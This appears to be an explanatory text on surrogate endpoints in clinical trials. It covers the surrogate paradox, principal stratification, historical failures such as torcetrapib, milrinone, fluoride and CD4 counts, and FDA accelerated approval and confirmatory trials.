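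A common cause of the marker and the outcome can make a harmful change in the marker look beneficial. Suppose a good marker lowers everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 90% to 80% in 50 robust people and from 50% to 40% in 50 frail people. Without treatment, 40 of the robust people have a good marker but only 10 of the frail people do. Survival is 72% among people with a good marker and 58% among the rest, because most people with a good marker are robust. A treatment that gave everyone a good marker would reduce the number of survivors from 65 to 60. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to such unobserved common causes. Randomisation does not remove them, because investigators randomise the treatment and not the marker.

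### When the effects fall on different people

The paradox can also occur when the treatment has no direct effect and a good marker helps most people. For example, the treatment might turn a bad marker into a good one in 20 of 100 patients, who die because of this change. In the other 80, the treatment doesn't change the marker. Half of these 80 have a good marker, which saves them, and the other half have a bad marker and die. The table shows what would happen to these 100 patients with and without treatment.

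| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Good marker, survived | 40 | 40 |
| Good marker, died | 0 | 20 |
| Bad marker, survived | 20 | 0 |
| Bad marker, died | 40 | 40 |
| All with a good marker | 40 | 60 |
| All survivors | 60 | 40 |

Treatment raises the number of patients with a good marker from 40 to 60 but cuts the number of survivors from 60 to 40. Within each group, patients with a good marker are still more likely to survive. Without treatment, all patients with a good marker survive, compared with a third of those with a bad one. With treatment, two-thirds of patients with a good marker survive, compared with none of those with a bad one.

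The example also meets Chen and colleagues' stricter definition. If some other method gave all 100 patients a good marker, 80 would survive, and if all had a bad marker, only 20 would. Giving good markers to 60 randomly chosen patients instead of 40 would raise the expected number of survivors from 44 to 56. The treatment does harm because it improves the marker only in the 20 patients who would survive with a bad marker and die with a good one.

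The hidden difference between the two kinds of patient is also a common cause, since it affects both who has a good marker without treatment and who survives. The paradox always requires a hidden link like this when the marker has only two values and the treatment has no direct effect, but it can occur without one when the marker has more values. Suppose 100 patients all start with a reading of 50, anyone who falls to 40 dies, and readings above 50 bring no benefit. A drug that raises 90 patients to 52 and lowers 10 to 40 improves the average reading to 50.8 but kills ten people.

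Ju and Geng therefore proposed comparing the whole distribution of readings instead of the averages. This would reveal the problem with this last drug, because the share of patients with a reading of 40 rises from zero to 10%. It would miss the problem in the table's 100 patients, because their distribution of the marker improves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that averages and distributions both describe populations, so either can look consistent while the treatment harms some individuals.

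### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

The correlation between marker and outcome is imperfect in all of these examples, but a closer correlation would not solve the problem. Baker and Kramer (2003) showed this in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, using a graph with the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the true endpoint on the vertical. Within each randomised group, every patient lies exactly on a straight line, so the surrogate predicts the outcome without error, but the two groups have different lines.

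Suppose that higher values are worse for both the surrogate and the outcome. In the control group, each patient's outcome score is twice the surrogate, and in the treated group it is three times the surrogate. If the treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, the average outcome score rises from 20 to 24. An investigator who knew only that the surrogate fell and that it correlated perfectly with the outcome in both groups would conclude that the treatment worked.

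Baker and Kramer explained how the lines might come to differ with the example of adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Aspirin reduces the number of people who have them. Even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, some adenomas are dangerous and others never become cancer. A person's risk is

risk of cancer = P(adenoma) × P(dangerous, given adenoma) × P(cancer, given dangerous)

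Suppose that 40% of untreated people have an adenoma, a quarter of those adenomas are dangerous, and a fifth of the dangerous ones turn into cancer, so the risk of cancer is 2%. A drug that prevented only harmless adenomas could cut the share of people with any adenoma to 30%, but a third of the remaining adenomas would then be dangerous and the risk would still be 2%. To raise the risk, the drug would also have to make dangerous adenomas more common or more likely to progress. A surrogate can therefore lie on the only path to the disease and still fail if it counts things with different risks as the same.

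### What would rule the paradox out

VanderWeele showed that investigators could rule out the surrogate paradox if they knew that the treatment had no harmful direct effect, that no hidden factor influenced both the surrogate and the outcome, and that the treatment improved the surrogate in the same people who benefit from a better surrogate. Even a trial that records every death cannot fully establish any of these conditions.

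The table of 100 patients cannot show whether the drug killed 20 of them directly or by improving their marker. The counts would be the same if those patients had died from a toxic effect unrelated to the marker. The difference matters when choosing another drug, because one that had the same effect on the marker without the toxicity could keep these patients alive if toxicity was the cause, but not if the improved marker was.

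A drug can have effects that the surrogate misses even when its effect on the outcome matches the prediction. In the Institute of Medicine lecture, Fleming imagined a diabetes drug that reduced cardiovascular events by 20%, exactly as its effect on blood sugar had predicted. The drug might still have other benefits and harms that happened to cancel out, and a trial would not reveal them because it measures only the net effect.

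Hidden common causes are by definition unmeasured. Nobody can observe whether the two effects occur in the same people either, because each patient receives either the treatment or the control, and nobody can see what the other would have done to that patient's marker.

Meeting a formal definition of a surrogate does not exclude the paradox either. Chen and colleagues showed that it can occur with a statistical surrogate (one that satisfies Prentice's full capture), a principal surrogate, or a strong surrogate (one that lies on every causal path from the treatment to the outcome). Full capture does guarantee the right direction for a two-valued marker that predicts survival, but Chen and colleagues define the paradox by what the marker causes. A hidden common cause can make a marker be associated with death even though it prevents deaths, and full capture then leads someone who reasons from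 the biology alone to the wrong conclusion.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that investigators can test because they involve only observed data, which is an advance on untestable conditions. But the data come from earlier drugs, so applying the result to a new drug still requires assuming that it acts like the earlier ones.

### Principal stratification

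Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different approach in 2002. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, they treated each patient as having two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, though investigators can observe only one of them. The surrogate likewise has two potential values, S₀ without treatment and S₁ with it. Principal stratification sorts patients into groups, or strata, by this pair of values.

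A patient's pair, like age or sex, does not depend on which treatment the patient receives. Treated and untreated patients within a stratum are therefore still alike on average, and any difference in their outcomes is an effect of the treatment. This isn't true of patients grouped only by their reading after treatment. In the invented trial, the 60 treated patients with a good marker include 20 whose marker the drug improved, while the 40 untreated patients with a good marker include none. Comparing these two groups suggests that treatment cuts survival from 100% to 67% in people with a good marker, but comparing patients within each stratum gives a different result.

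| Marker untreated, then treated | Patients | Survivors untreated | Survivors treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad, bad | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Frangakis and Rubin required *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes the ideal as little or no effect on the outcome where S₀ equals S₁, and some effect where they differ. The invented marker meets both conditions, although the treatment kills everyone whose marker it improves. Investigators therefore have to check the direction of the effect as well as where it occurs. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, proposed a surface that shows how the effect on the outcome varies with the effect on the surrogate. For the invented marker, the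 surface would show harm where the treatment changes a bad marker to a good one.

Investigators cannot observe which stratum a patient is in. A treated patient with a good marker might have had one without the drug, or might have it because of the drug. If investigators assume that the treatment never makes anyone's marker worse, they can work out that the strata in the example contain 40, 40 and 20 patients, but not who belongs to each.

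The observed counts are consistent with the table, where the drug kills all 20 patients whose marker it improves. They are equally consistent with a drug that saves all 20 of those patients but kills 20 others whose marker was good anyway and 20 whose marker stayed bad. In the second case, the marker would fail the test of causal necessity. A larger trial could not distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same results.

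Researchers can narrow the possibilities with pre-treatment measurements that predict how a patient's marker will respond, or with further assumptions. The task is easier for some vaccines because people who have never been exposed to the infection have no antibodies to it without vaccination, so S₀ is known, as it is not for most surrogates. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, wrote that the approach was elegant but had not yet led to convincing applications, largely because the unobserved probabilities were hard to estimate. He still expected causal inference to play a key role in future validation.

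### How far trial-level evidence helps

Comparing treatment effects across many trials avoids much of this difficulty. Each trial randomises patients, so the treatment's estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome are both causal, even if hidden factors link the two within patients. The effect on the outcome also includes everything the treatment did to it, whether through the surrogate or not. If drugs that improve the surrogate have consistently improved the outcome, direct harms and mismatched effects must rarely have outweighed those drugs' benefits.

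Investigators can also estimate the risk of a paradox without knowing its cause. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* does this and notes that tests of a surrogate do not fully exclude the paradox. In the invented cancer trials that illustrated the surrogate threshold effect, about 9% of drugs with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression would shorten survival, compared with about 0.1% of those with a hazard ratio of 0.60.

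To apply these percentages to a new drug, we must assume that it resembles a random draw from the drugs already tested. Fleming used the term *bridging* for applying a validated surrogate to a treatment that may work differently. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, warned that success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next, even in the same class.

Even evidence from many kinds of drug can mislead. Fleming recalled that such evidence had seemed to support blood lipids as a surrogate for coronary disease until a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that improved lipids, found more deaths among patients taking it. The scatter around a line fitted to past trial results shows how much those drugs differed from one another, but gives no estimate of how far a drug with a new mechanism might depart from all of them.

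## Other surrogates that misled

Other drugs besides encainide and flecainide improved a surrogate but harmed patients through an unrelated action. Some drugs changed the surrogate in a way that did not help patients, or did not change it for long enough. At least one helped patients without affecting the surrogate.

### Harm through an unrelated action

Heart attacks tend to be less common in people with more HDL (high-density lipoprotein) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, and more common in people with more LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

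The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and the investigators randomised half to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% on torcetrapib and LDL had fallen by 25%. But 93 people on torcetrapib died, against 59 on atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, which torcetrapib was meant to prevent, were 25% more frequent. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 and abandoned the drug.

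The investigators found signs of a separate effect on the adrenal glands. Patients on torcetrapib had more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and less potassium in the blood. Their systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg. Going by pooled trials of blood pressure drugs, that rise would increase strokes by about 16%, so the rise alone is unlikely to explain the extra deaths. Aldosterone may also have harmed the heart in other ways.

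Later CETP blockers did not raise aldosterone, which suggests that torcetrapib's toxicity had nothing to do with HDL. But two of them, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL substantially without preventing heart attacks. A third, anacetrapib, doubled HDL in a trial of more than 30,000 people but cut major coronary events by only 9%, about what its effect on non-HDL cholesterol would predict. Torcetrapib therefore seems to have failed both because it was toxic and because raising HDL by blocking CETP brought little or no benefit to offset the harm.

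Milrinone treats heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood, by making the heart contract more forcefully. Fleming and DeMets put the yearly risk of death in severe cases at 20% to 40%. Researchers judged new heart failure drugs by cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute), ejection fraction and how much exercise patients could manage. Milrinone improved cardiac output and exercise tolerance, but the FDA worried about long-term harm because other drugs that stimulate the heart had caused concern.

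PROMISE, a double-blind trial that randomised patients to milrinone or placebo, justified that worry. In the milrinone group, 29% of patients died, compared with 23% on placebo (P = 0.04), or about one extra death for every 17 patients treated. The usual explanation is that milrinone makes a failing heart work harder and leaves it more prone to fatal arrhythmias, although comparing death rates cannot confirm this.

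Flosequinan took the opposite approach, widening the blood vessels to reduce the heart's workload, and had a similar result. The FDA approved it for patients whom other drugs had failed, on condition that the manufacturer complete a survival trial. That trial, PROFILE, found a relative risk of death of 1.43, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Other treatments that improved the same measurements did prolong life, so good heart function after treatment could accompany either longer or shorter survival.

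Exercise tolerance is an awkward case because being able to walk further matters to a patient in itself. Someone with severe heart failure might reasonably accept a higher risk of death in exchange for easier breathing. Fleming and DeMets answered that patients and doctors cannot make that choice without knowing the effect on survival, which only a long trial can measure.

Two older heart drugs, like encainide, improved heart rhythm but were linked to more deaths. Quinidine helps keep the heart in normal rhythm after doctors have corrected atrial fibrillation. In a meta-analysis of six trials, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25% of patients not taking it, but mortality was 2.9% with quinidine and 0.8% without it. Doctors gave lidocaine after heart attacks to prevent dangerous rhythms. With the drug, the risk of ventricular tachycardia (a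 fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles) fell by a third, but the death rate rose by a third.

### Dense bone and shortened dystrophin

Women lose bone after menopause, and those with less dense bones break them more often. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and many doctors prescribed it for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it for that use. Riggs and colleagues randomised 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures to fluoride or placebo and followed them for four years.

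Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in women taking fluoride. Yet they had 72 new fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the placebo group (P = 0.01), and 163 new fractures in the spine, against 136. Fleming and DeMets count both differences against the drug, but the spinal one could easily be chance. Even if every fracture were an independent event, a gap of 27 would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is larger because one woman can break several bones. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the fractures outside the spine. For the spine, the trial shows only that a very large gain in density brought no visible protection.

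Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the bones brittle. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but the bone's strength also depends on how that mineral is structured. The scan was also arguably taken in the wrong place, since fluoride added bone mainly to the spongy interior of the vertebrae, while density in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone, fell by about 4%. Bone density predicted fractures in untreated women because their denser bones were made of normal bone.

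A gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy may have a similar problem. Boys with this disease lack working dystrophin, a protein that muscle cells need to keep their structure, and they gradually lose the ability to walk. The full dystrophin gene is too big to fit in the modified virus that delivers the therapy to the muscles, so Pfizer's therapy, fordadistrogene movaparvovec, carried a much shorter gene, which makes a shortened protein called mini-dystrophin.

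An obvious surrogate is the amount of dystrophin in a muscle biopsy. Pfizer (2020) reported that three boys on the higher dose had an average of 51.6% of the normal level a year after treatment. *AAV mini-dystrophin gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, the report of that early trial, concluded that the boys' abilities had mostly stabilised or improved. But the trial had no placebo group, so its investigators compared the boys with patients from outside the trial, and the staff who scored the boys' movements knew they had received the therapy.

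CIFFREO removed both weaknesses. Pfizer randomised 114 boys who could still walk, 79 to the therapy and 35 to placebo, and neither their families nor the researchers knew which they had received. The main endpoint was the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, which grades 17 skills from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 34. The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2020) reproduces, lists dystrophin in biopsies as a secondary outcome.

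Pfizer's *Plain Language Clinical Study Summary* (2025) reports that the average change in motor score after 52 weeks was about the same in both groups. According to the *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting*, biopsies from treated boys contained the shortened protein, so the therapy did reach the muscles. It also caused serious side effects. Four of the 79 treated boys developed inflammation of the heart muscle, compared with none of the 35 on placebo.

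At the same meeting, doctors who had worked on gene therapy trials objected that the motor score records whether a boy can perform a task, and so would miss an improvement in how fast he does it. That may matter for other gene therapies, but it does not strengthen the case for this one, because CIFFREO also timed the boys as they ran or walked 10 metres and got up from the floor, and found no meaningful difference in either speed.

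But the trial was small. With 79 boys in one group and 35 in the other, it had 80% power only to detect a difference of at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only a year, and the disease progresses over many years.

One plausible explanation is that the biopsy measures how much dystrophin is present rather than how well it works. A boy with "51.6% of normal" has about half the usual amount, but in a shortened form, and *Advances and clinical potential of epigenome editing* notes that a shortened dystrophin of this kind does not work as fully as the natural one. Another review, *From molecular correction to functional rescue*, warns against concluding that mini-dystrophin cannot work, and points instead to the dose and type of virus and to immune reactions. Pfizer's researchers attributed muscle weakness in two of the boys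 to an immune response to the therapy, so damage of this kind could have cancelled some of the benefit. CIFFREO can't separate these explanations. Either is a problem for using dystrophin as a surrogate, because boys with the protein in their muscles did no better than boys without it.

### Blood sugar and cholesterol

Some markers, such as blood sugar, predict outcomes well when doctors change them in one way and badly when doctors change them in another. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects the average level over the previous two or three months. People with diabetes and a high HbA1c have more heart attacks and die earlier.

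The ACCORD trial tested whether bringing HbA1c close to normal would help people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The investigators randomised 10,251 patients to an intensive target of below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0% to 7.9%. Doctors could use any of the standard drugs to reach these targets. Within a year, the typical HbA1c was 6.4% under intensive treatment and 7.5% under standard treatment.

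After an average of 3.5 years, 257 of the 5,128 people in the intensive group had died (5.0%), compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group (4.0%). The hazard ratio was 1.22 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the investigators ended the intensive treatment early. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, so lowering blood sugar may have had some benefit.

The confidence interval only just excludes 1, and ADVANCE, a similar trial of 11,140 people that lowered HbA1c less aggressively, found no increase in deaths. There is therefore stronger evidence that intensive treatment failed to reduce deaths than that it generally increases them.

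Nobody has explained the extra deaths convincingly. Later analyses could not attribute them to dangerously low blood sugar, although episodes that needed medical help were about three times as common in the intensive group. One of those analyses found that, within the intensive group, people with a lower average HbA1c were less likely to die. The excess over standard treatment occurred mainly among people whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite the effort to lower it. People who responded well to treatment did better, as did the patients in CAST's run-in whose beats were easy to suppress, but in both trials the randomised comparison did not support the treatment.

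The choice of diabetes drug seems to matter as much to survival as the blood sugar reading. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, overweight people who took metformin had 36% fewer deaths than those treated mainly by diet. Others who took insulin or a sulphonylurea, an older type of diabetes pill, had blood sugar about as low, but their death rate was not clearly reduced. The metformin group had only 342 people, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, adds the ELIXA trial, in which treatment lowered glucose and HbA1c without improving survival.

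Cholesterol has a similar history, though it ended better. Fleming and DeMets describe a meta-analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones, fibrates and other ways of lowering it. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality was 1% higher. These figures are consistent if about 70 of every 100 deaths without treatment were coronary, because treatment would then cut those 70 to about 64 and raise the other 30 to about 37, or about 101 in total.

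In those trials, cholesterol would have passed as a surrogate for coronary death but failed as a surrogate for death from any cause. Then a Scandinavian trial of the statin simvastatin found that it lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths from any cause by 30%. The earlier treatments had lowered cholesterol much less, and some had probably done harm that statins do not. A doctor relying on cholesterol alone could have distinguished a statin from a fibrate or a hormone only by how far cholesterol fell.

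### CD4 counts in HIV

By the early 1990s, researchers were using the CD4 count to judge new HIV drugs, because patients with lower counts are closer to AIDS. Fleming reviewed 16 major trials of nucleoside analogues, the first class of HIV drugs, and for each one compared the treatment's effect on the count with its effect on patients. Fleming and DeMets give the results.

| Effect of treatment on patients | Trials | Trials with a significantly better CD4 count |
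|---|---|---|
| Delayed AIDS or death | 8 | 7 |
| Did not delay AIDS or death | 8 | 6 |
| Improved survival | 4 | 2 |
| Did not change survival | 7 | 6 |

In three more trials, survival and the CD4 count moved in opposite directions.

The CD4 count improved in seven of the eight trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death (top row), but also in six of the eight where it did not (second row). Treatment delayed AIDS or death in 54% of the trials with an improved count (seven of 13), compared with 50% of all 16 trials. Knowing that a drug had raised the CD4 count therefore gave almost no new information about whether it would delay AIDS or death. The record was worse for survival, which improved in only two of the eight trials with a better count (last two rows).

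A tally like this exaggerates the failure somewhat. It counts a drug as ineffective if its trial showed no significant delay, but some trials may have had too few patients to detect one. The regression that Daniels and Hughes later fitted to HIV trials does not have this problem.

Concorde, one of the three trials that went the wrong way, was large and long enough to be informative. It randomised 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms to start zidovudine either immediately or when symptoms appeared. Over three years, the immediate group kept an advantage of 30 to 35 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre. But 175 people in that group developed AIDS or a related illness or died, against 171 in the deferred group. Deaths alone numbered 95 in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so Concorde does not establish that early zidovudine increased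 deaths, but it does make a worthwhile benefit over three years very unlikely. Many doctors had been under pressure to prescribe the drug to people without symptoms.

The most likely explanation is that the effect was too small and did not last. Healthy adults usually have 500 to 1,500 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre, so a gain of 30 to 35 is slight. HIV makes many errors when it copies itself, and when patients take a single drug, resistant variants soon replace the rest. The virus then multiplies again while the CD4 count is still slightly raised. Zidovudine's toxicity may have cancelled the small benefit that remained.

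Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, later proved a much better surrogate than the CD4 count, partly because it measures what the drugs act on. Viral replication drives the loss of CD4 cells. The CD4 count measures damage that has already happened, and it also varies for other reasons.

The other reason is that treatment improved. Earlier drugs had lowered viral load only briefly, but from about 1996 doctors combined three drugs, and the virus could become resistant only by acquiring several mutations at once. Viral load then fell below the level tests could detect and stayed there. In a trial published in 1997, 11% of patients on two older drugs developed AIDS or died in less than a year, compared with 6% of those who also took the protease inhibitor indinavir. Keeping the virus undetectable proved a good guide to survival, unlike the earlier temporary dips. The validity of viral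 load as an endpoint therefore depended partly on specifying how far it must fall and for how long.

### Benefits that a surrogate missed

Interferon-gamma treats chronic granulomatous disease, in which immune cells engulf bacteria but cannot produce the burst of reactive oxygen, including superoxide, that normally kills them. Children with the disease get repeated infections, which can be fatal. Researchers expected the drug to help by increasing superoxide production, so the natural surrogates were the amount of superoxide the cells made and how well they killed bacteria in the laboratory.

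The original plan for the trial was to keep the control group on placebo only long enough to compare those two measurements. Before the trial began, the investigators extended the placebo period so they could count serious infections. Interferon-gamma reduced the rate of these infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on superoxide or bacterial killing. Under the original plan, the investigators would have concluded that the drug had failed.

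Either the drug strengthens some other part of the immune system, or it changes bacterial killing by an amount that matters in the body but is too small for the laboratory tests to detect. The distinction makes no difference to the children, but it matters for the next drug, because a more sensitive test would solve the problem only if the second explanation is right.

DeMets gives another example from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. At early eye examinations, people under tight blood sugar control had more microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye that are an early sign of diabetic damage. Tight control benefited them in the long run, but investigators who had stopped at the early examinations would have thought it harmful.

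### Why these cases give no failure rate

All these cases come from lists compiled to warn against surrogates. DeMets's list has nine entries under a heading about failures, and Fleming and DeMets chose most of their examples to explain how surrogates go wrong. Such lists are good evidence about the mechanisms of failure, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next surrogate is to fail, because they leave out the successes. Ten failures would be a 50% failure rate among 20 surrogates but only 1% among 1,000.

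It is hard to guess whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the lists suggest, because a failure becomes known only if someone runs a trial of the true endpoint. Researchers are more likely to run one when they already have doubts, as the FDA did about milrinone, so the drugs with known results may be worse than average. But a harmful drug can stay in use without appearing on any list if it reaches the market on a surrogate and nobody counts deaths. Missed benefits appear in the records even less often, since companies usually abandon a drug that does not move the surrogate. Interferon-gamma is a known case only because its investigators changed their plan in time.

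Some entries may also be on the list because the trials were too small. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of nearly 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, in which adding leucovorin to fluorouracil raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank from 11% to 23%. Survival hardly differed, with a relative risk of 0.97. They suggested that few tumours had disappeared completely, that many responses had been short and that the treatment's toxicity had offset some of the gain. A 2004 update of the meta-analysis, with about 3,300 patients, found a small survival benefit. Median survival was 11.7 months with leucovorin and 10.5 months without it. Tumour shrinkage had correctly predicted a benefit but greatly exaggerated its size.

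To estimate how often surrogates fail, researchers need every trial of a given kind, whatever its result. Fleming's review of CD4 counts comes closest because it included the largest trials of one class of drugs, whether or not the count had misled. Of the 13 trials in which the count improved, six found no delay in AIDS or death, a failure rate of 46%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 75%. The estimate covers only one marker and one class of drugs, mostly given singly or in pairs.

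## Deciding whether a surrogate is good enough

Nobody knows how often surrogates fail in general, so regulators have to judge each one on incomplete evidence. If they wait for a trial of the true endpoint and the drug works, patients who could have taken it die or get worse. If they approve the drug based on a surrogate and it doesn't work, patients take something useless or harmful, perhaps instead of a better treatment.

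### Weighing delay against error

Let p be the probability that a drug helps patients, given what it did to the surrogate. Suppose it prevents B deaths per 100 patients a year if it helps, and causes H deaths if it doesn't. Early approval saves lives on balance if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which means that p must exceed H / (B + H).

In a disease with a high death rate, a good drug might prevent 5 deaths per 100 patients a year, and a bad one might cause 1 through side effects. Early approval is worthwhile if the drug has more than a one-in-six chance of working. In CAST, by contrast, about 4 in 100 patients on placebo died within a year, so a drug that prevented 30% of deaths would have saved about 1.2 lives per 100. Encainide and flecainide instead caused about 5.8 extra deaths or cardiac arrests per 100 patients a year, so doctors would have needed to be at least 83% sure that the drugs worked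 to justify prescribing them.

The required probability also depends on how long each mistake lasts. Early approval of a good drug helps patients only until the outcome trial would have reported, but a bad drug does harm until it leaves the market. If early approval brings the drug in the first example forward by three years, and a bad drug would stay on sale for six, the required probability rises from 17% to 29%.

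Regulators rarely have good estimates of any of these quantities. But the arithmetic explains why the United States reserves accelerated approval for serious conditions with few treatments, and why Congress has tried to get failed drugs off the market sooner.

### Regular and accelerated approval

A validated surrogate can support regular approval and a weaker one only accelerated approval, but some entries in FDA's table of surrogates carry further conditions. Bone density can support regular approval of an osteoporosis drug for men, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Sodium fluoride, which made bones denser without preventing fractures, would not have met that condition. FDA also leaves out of the table any surrogate that supported an accelerated approval if the confirmatory trials then failed to show the expected benefit.

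Accelerated approval began in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how its use spread from infections to cancer and then to rare diseases, where it also lets small companies start earning revenue sooner. The report comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices.

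The confirmatory trial was the weak point. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, and the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates.

Congress responded late that year with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it can withdraw drugs through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. In later guidance, the agency said a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and is making progress.

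The old withdrawal procedure was slow. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a confirmatory trial failed, but the agency did not withdraw it until April 2023. The agency first used the new procedure on the myeloma drug Pepaxto, which it withdrew in February 2024, about seven months after proposing to do so.

None of this applies to a drug that gets regular approval on a surrogate. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* notes that companies also use surrogates outside accelerated approval, where the link to patients' outcomes is legally assumed to be known already.

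### How strong the evidence is

In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Joshua Wallach and colleagues took 37 surrogate markers from the FDA's table for chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for meta-analyses of each marker's association with any clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the markers (59%), according to Emory University.

The other 15 markers had 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 marker-outcome pairs. Researchers reported a correlation or an R² for 59 of those pairs, and only 10 of the 59 had at least one value that Wallach and colleagues classed as high.

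A marker can be a good surrogate without a meta-analysis. The FDA may have unpublished trial data, and for some diseases the biology is convincing enough without a regression, as it is for clearing the hepatitis C virus. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA officials themselves had said that regular approvals based on surrogates usually rested, at a minimum, on meta-analyses of clinical trials. The federation wants the agency to publish the strength of the evidence for each surrogate in its table, because drug companies treat everything listed there as accepted.

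Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses numerical limits. As *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* explains, these apply to the 95% confidence interval for R, the correlation between treatment effects across trials. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower limit is at least 0.85, invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less, and uncertain otherwise. Ge and colleagues' interval for minimal residual disease in myeloma, converted from R² to R, runs from about 0.53 to 0.94, so that surrogate would be uncertain. When there are few trials, most surrogates will be uncertain, and the decision will depend on judgement.

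### What became of the drugs

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of them had converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years. More recent studies count cancer drugs separately from other products. Craven (2025), in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*, reports on 50 products outside cancer that Ian Liu and colleagues followed. A similar study of cancer drugs by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, published in *JAMA* in 2024, covered 46 uses that the FDA had approved more than five years earlier.

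| | Outside cancer, approved 2013–2024 | Cancer, approved 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 50 | 46 |
| Converted to regular approval | 19 (38%) | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 3 (6%) | 10 (22%) |
| Still on accelerated approval | 28 (56%) | 7 (15%) |

The columns are not directly comparable because many of the products outside cancer were too recent for their trials to have finished. Also, twelve of the 50 were vaccines, for which an antibody response is often a good surrogate.

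Conversion to regular approval is also limited evidence that a drug benefits patients. Of the 19 converted products outside cancer, 10 converted on the basis of another surrogate result, and seven had the same endpoint in both the original and the confirmatory trial. In cancer, 29 of the 46 uses had converted, but only 20 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Liu told Craven that once a drug has regular approval, the FDA can no longer require a trial of clinical outcomes, and the company has little incentive to run one that might fail.

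Most cancer drugs never face a mandatory confirmatory trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a July 2026 *JAMA* study in which Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined all 385 approvals of drugs for solid tumours in adults from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter of the approvals were accelerated. The main endpoints changed a great deal over the period.

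| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival as main endpoint | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival as main endpoint | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate as main endpoint | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| Single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Its growing use may be largely due to the spread of single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the new drug. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so investigators can interpret a response without a control group, which they can't do with survival. But Shkabari and colleagues note that response rate correlates with survival even more weakly than progression-free survival does. They want the FDA to use accelerated approval more often, because regular approval on a surrogate removes the obligation to confirm that the drug helps patients.

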